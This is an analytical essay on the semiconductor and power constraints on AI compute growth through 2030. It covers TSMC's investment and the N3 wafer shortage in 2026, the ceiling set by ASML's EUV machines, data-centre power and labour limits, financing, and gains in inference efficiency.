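AI companies could easily afford more fabs. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that Nvidia's 2025 earnings of about $100 billion would cover three years of TSMC's entire capex, which had averaged about $30 billion a year over five years. They attributed a fifth of TSMC's capacity to Nvidia, so about $6 billion of TSMC's annual investment supported $200 billion of Nvidia's revenue. They called this gap a "fab CapEx overhang".

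The one-fifth figure is a rough estimate based on revenue, and Epoch AI's wafer count puts Nvidia's share of advanced silicon at 7.4%. A smaller share would widen the gap. But as one reader objected in the comments, the comparison doesn't show whether the fabs already planned will be enough. It is also of little use for judging timing, because a fab funded in 2025 can't be finished in 2026.

Ben Thompson thinks TSMC has invested too little. In *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in early 2026, he pointed out that TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as the large cloud companies were rapidly increasing theirs after the release of ChatGPT. He doesn't call this irrational. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are fixed, so if orders disappear, it still has to pay for its buildings and machines, and the excess capacity can push down prices for years.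 If TSMC builds too little, most of the lost revenue would have gone to its customers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chips used about $15 billion of silicon and packaging in 2025, a small fraction of what Nvidia alone earned.

TSMC also had good reasons to doubt the boom. AI chips accounted for about 3% of its advanced wafers in 2023, and Dean cites reports that the N5 and N3 lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. A large expansion would have meant building new fabs while existing ones were partly idle. As an example of the risk, Patel and Dean recall that gas turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s for an expected surge in electricity demand, and the collapse that followed nearly bankrupted some of them. Wei said that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that he had spent months questioning his customers and their customers before committing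 to more capital spending.

Thompson blames TSMC's low capital spending in those years for the shortage that cloud companies were reporting by late 2025. Epoch AI's data only partly support this, because wafers were not the main limit in 2025, TSMC had expanded packaging very quickly, and other companies make the memory. The flat spending mattered more for the following years, when AI chips would need many more N3 wafers.

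He argues that asking TSMC to build more won't work, because it would have to take back a risk it has already declined. He wants Samsung or Intel to compete with TSMC, which would give it a reason to fear losing orders. But a chip designer needs years to get a product working on another company's process, and the result may be worse. Customers could also take on some of the risk by paying for capacity in advance. Patel and Dean noted that Nvidia could afford to subsidise entire new nodes, but doubted it would do so directly.

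## 2026: a shortage of wafers and the dispute over chips and power

AI chip designers had enough processor silicon in 2025, when most of their chips were still made on TSMC's N5 process and phone chips used much of the N3 capacity. In 2026 nearly all the designers were moving to N3 at once, and wafers ran short about two years earlier than Aschenbrenner and Dean had expected.

### The move to N3

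The shortage arose partly because several companies' AI chips needed N3 wafers at about the same time, as Chiam and colleagues explained in March 2026. Google's seventh-generation TPU was in production on N3 in 2025. Nvidia is moving in 2026 from Blackwell, which uses a version of N5, to Rubin, which uses N3. Amazon's Trainium3 also uses N3, as do the CPUs and network switches in Rubin's racks.

Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC has no spare cleanroom space (the dust-free halls where the machines stand) for more machines. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and move some production steps to other fabs, but still fall short of demand for two years.

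Much of the gap between the 60% and the 12% of advanced wafers that AI chips used in 2025 comes from the choice of nodes. If N3 is still 37% of TSMC's combined N3 and N5 output, as it was in 2025, 60% of N3 is about 22% of the two nodes together, before adding the N5 wafers for Blackwell, which Nvidia still ships in larger numbers than Rubin. Chiam and colleagues also count CPUs and network chips, which raises their figure relative to Epoch AI's. AI's share of the two nodes therefore seems to have roughly doubled in a year, a big increase but well short of fivefold. The new share is also close to the 25% that Aschenbrenner had tentatively forecast for 2026.

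Meanwhile, packaging was becoming easier to get. TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would sit idle. Chip designers can also send some of the packaging to outside firms such as Amkor, or use Intel's rival process.

### What phones could still give up

Phones were the obvious source of more N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and thought rising memory prices would hurt phone sales.

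| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra Google TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

The larger shift works out to only about six Rubins per wafer, compared with 28 to 35 H100s. A Rubin has much more silicon than an H100, and the estimate presumably also counts the N3 chips around it in the rack.

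Each of those extra chips would also need HBM. Memory makers had been willing to make more of it because it earned better margins than ordinary memory, but by March 2026 rising prices for ordinary memory had erased that advantage. HBM also takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. Some analysts therefore consider memory a tighter constraint than wafers. Chuang (2026) made that case in July in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used HBM shipments rather than wafers to estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce through 2027. The two limits are close enough that easing one shortage would soon make the other the main constraint.

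### TSMC's spending catches up

In January, TSMC itself had named chips as the tighter limit. On an earnings call that Stratechery quotes, Wei said he had asked the cloud companies about power. They replied that they had started working on it five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". TSMC also looked into turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no shortage.

Cloud companies have every reason to tell a supplier to make more, so this was weak evidence on its own. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that by October TSMC had sent a team to the US to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction, and had reviewed its customers' finances. TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply, and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It had a motive to sound confident, because Asian chip shares were falling that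 day on doubts about AI spending, but it was also investing its own money on the basis of that forecast.

In January TSMC planned capital spending of $52–56 billion for 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025. By October the range was $60–64 billion, according to the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, who also reports analysts' forecasts of $75–90 billion for 2027. At the October call TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but did not change its spending plan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The midpoint of the October range is about 50% above 2025 spending. Epoch AI had estimated that if TSMC's spending kept growing at that rate, its capacity would grow by about 27% a year.

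Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to wafer output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC has since brought forward its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027 and added another N3 fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. It also expects to double N2 output in 2027, which would help phone makers move off N3. Even so, Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

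Thompson had argued that only the fear of losing orders would make TSMC build more. In October Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. The company was assessing sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC ran the plant.

### A ceiling from ASML's machines

If TSMC and its rivals did build as many fabs as AI companies want, they would need EUV machines to fill them. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, used this to calculate a ceiling for 2030. (He is not the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel.) He measures chips by the power they draw:

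**gigawatts of new chips a year = EUV machines in use ÷ machines needed per gigawatt**

A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. The N3 wafers each go through an EUV machine about 20 times, or 1.1 million passes in all, and the other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes a year therefore require about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

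Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these machines. ASML can build about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects it to reach only about 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers would then have about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to produce 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. Patel expected the US to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030. The 109,000 wafers from a quarter of the phone orders would supply about 2 gigawatts.

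ASML's supply chain, rather than money, limits how many machines it can make. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. The supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, and a small, highly specialised workforce at the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. Patel also thinks that most of these suppliers don't expect demand on this scale and so plan for modest growth.

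Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the result can move:

| Assumption | New AI chips in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures, with every machine serving AI | 200 GW |
| The 100 machines from 2030 are not running yet | about 170 GW |
| Machines built from 2026 on are 50% faster | about 260 GW |
| Memory needs no EUV at all | about 350 GW |
| AI uses the same share of machines as in 2026 | 50–75 GW |

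For simplicity, Patel ignored improvements in the machines, although ASML has more than doubled their capabilities over the years. In the extreme case of memory, manufacturers hope to stack cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after. This would produce many more bits per pass, but they still plan to use EUV.

The last row matters most. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips a year that Patel gives for 2026 occupy roughly 70 to 105 machines, or roughly a third of the total. These figures are approximate because many of those chips are Blackwells. The stock of machines grows by only about 20% a year, at the top of the range that Epoch AI had assumed for leading-edge wafers in 2024. Most of the rise to 200 gigawatts would therefore have to come from reassigning machines that make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary memory. Without that shift, Altman's gigawatt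 a week would take most or all of the world's AI chips.

Chipmakers could also get past the ceiling by using older fabs. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, is only about three times slower than Blackwell at 16-bit arithmetic. Dylan Patel replied that models run across many chips, so slower connections between chips make the real gap much wider, though he conceded that a severe enough shortage could make 7 nm worthwhile. Computing power could also grow within the ceiling, which is measured in gigawatts, because a gigawatt of 2030 chips should do more work than a gigawatt of Rubins.

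### Chips or power?

According to Patel, the tightest limit on AI computing power was first packaging, then power and data centres, and has now moved back to chips because chip production takes longest to expand. Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months, while a fab takes two to three years.

He also thinks developers can get around a slow grid by generating power on site. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of data-centre orders, and developers are also turning to ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. This power is more expensive, but the extra cost is small compared with the cost of the chips. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

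The case for power and sites as the limit is that buying equipment does not guarantee a working data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, considers access to power, transmission and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as advances in models and chips. Patel himself said that data-centre delays had kept several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, from delivering all the capacity they had promised. He called labour a "humongous constraint". One 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas employed about 5,000 people. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. He expects builders to reduce the number of workers needed by assembling large sections in Asian factories.

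Local opposition is harder to solve with engineering. *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) lists it, along with Democratic control after the November 2026 midterm elections, among the new political risks to US project approvals and investment. The article is from Compute Forecast, a news site that shares its name with Dean's forecast. Patel argued in March that a large country always has somewhere else to build, but that argument is weaker if the opposition spreads to the remote areas he had in mind.

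Construction forecasts are also far below Patel's ceiling. The property firm JLL expects the world's data centres to grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. That adds 97 gigawatts over several years, about half of what Patel's machines could supply in one year. But a low forecast doesn't prove that sites are the limit, since developers won't build data centres for chips they don't expect to get.

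GPU rental prices don't settle the dispute either. They rose in 2026, even for older chips, but a shortage of either chips or power would raise them, because customers rent chips that are already running. Better evidence would be chips stored for lack of power, or powered data centres without enough chips. Patel's example of the second is Google, which filled data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough of its own TPUs. When Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year.

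On balance, chips look like the tighter limit for the industry in 2026 and 2027, though individual companies can still be short of buildings. It is much less clear whether that will hold after 2028, because TSMC's new fabs will be producing by then and local opposition may have grown.

### How long the money lasts

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. At that price, 200 gigawatts a year would cost $8.2 trillion. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together will probably invest a little over $800 billion in 2026, so buyers would run out of money long before they reached the limit of what ASML's machines could support, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

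These five companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and in 2026 their capital spending is on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. They have turned to debt, leases and joint ventures, which bring in new investors but expose them to losses if projects run late or chips become obsolete quickly.

A single lab can keep growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. In an example Epoch AI worked through in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own computing power every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. If the world total grows by only 2.5x a year, their share reaches about 80% in about three years.

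After that, the labs can't grow faster than chip production. Epoch AI calculated that the industry would then have to more than double its capex every year to keep up 4x growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Late in 2026, the labs' compute spending was still growing, by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, although part of any increase that year may just reflect higher rental prices.

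### More work from the same silicon

So far the shortage hasn't clearly slowed the industry down. Newly sold computing power is growing 2.5x a year, well below the roughly 6x of 2023, but Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that this rate has held since 2024. Any further slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July. Supply of a single designer's chips can still grow quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful models accounted for the rest of the increase.

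Counting FLOP/s also misses much of what new chips add. When a model answers a user or works as an agent, it produces text piece by piece, and the chips spend much of their time moving data from memory and to one another. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index that includes memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6×.

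Some of this improvement does not require a new process node. Patel estimated that Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the H100's generation, when both serve certain large Chinese models at high speed, although TSMC makes both on versions of N5. Better models also help, since an H100 can produce more and better text with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4.

A limit on chips is therefore a much looser limit on the work AI systems do. Li and Bye estimated that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of October 2026, or billions on cheaper ones.
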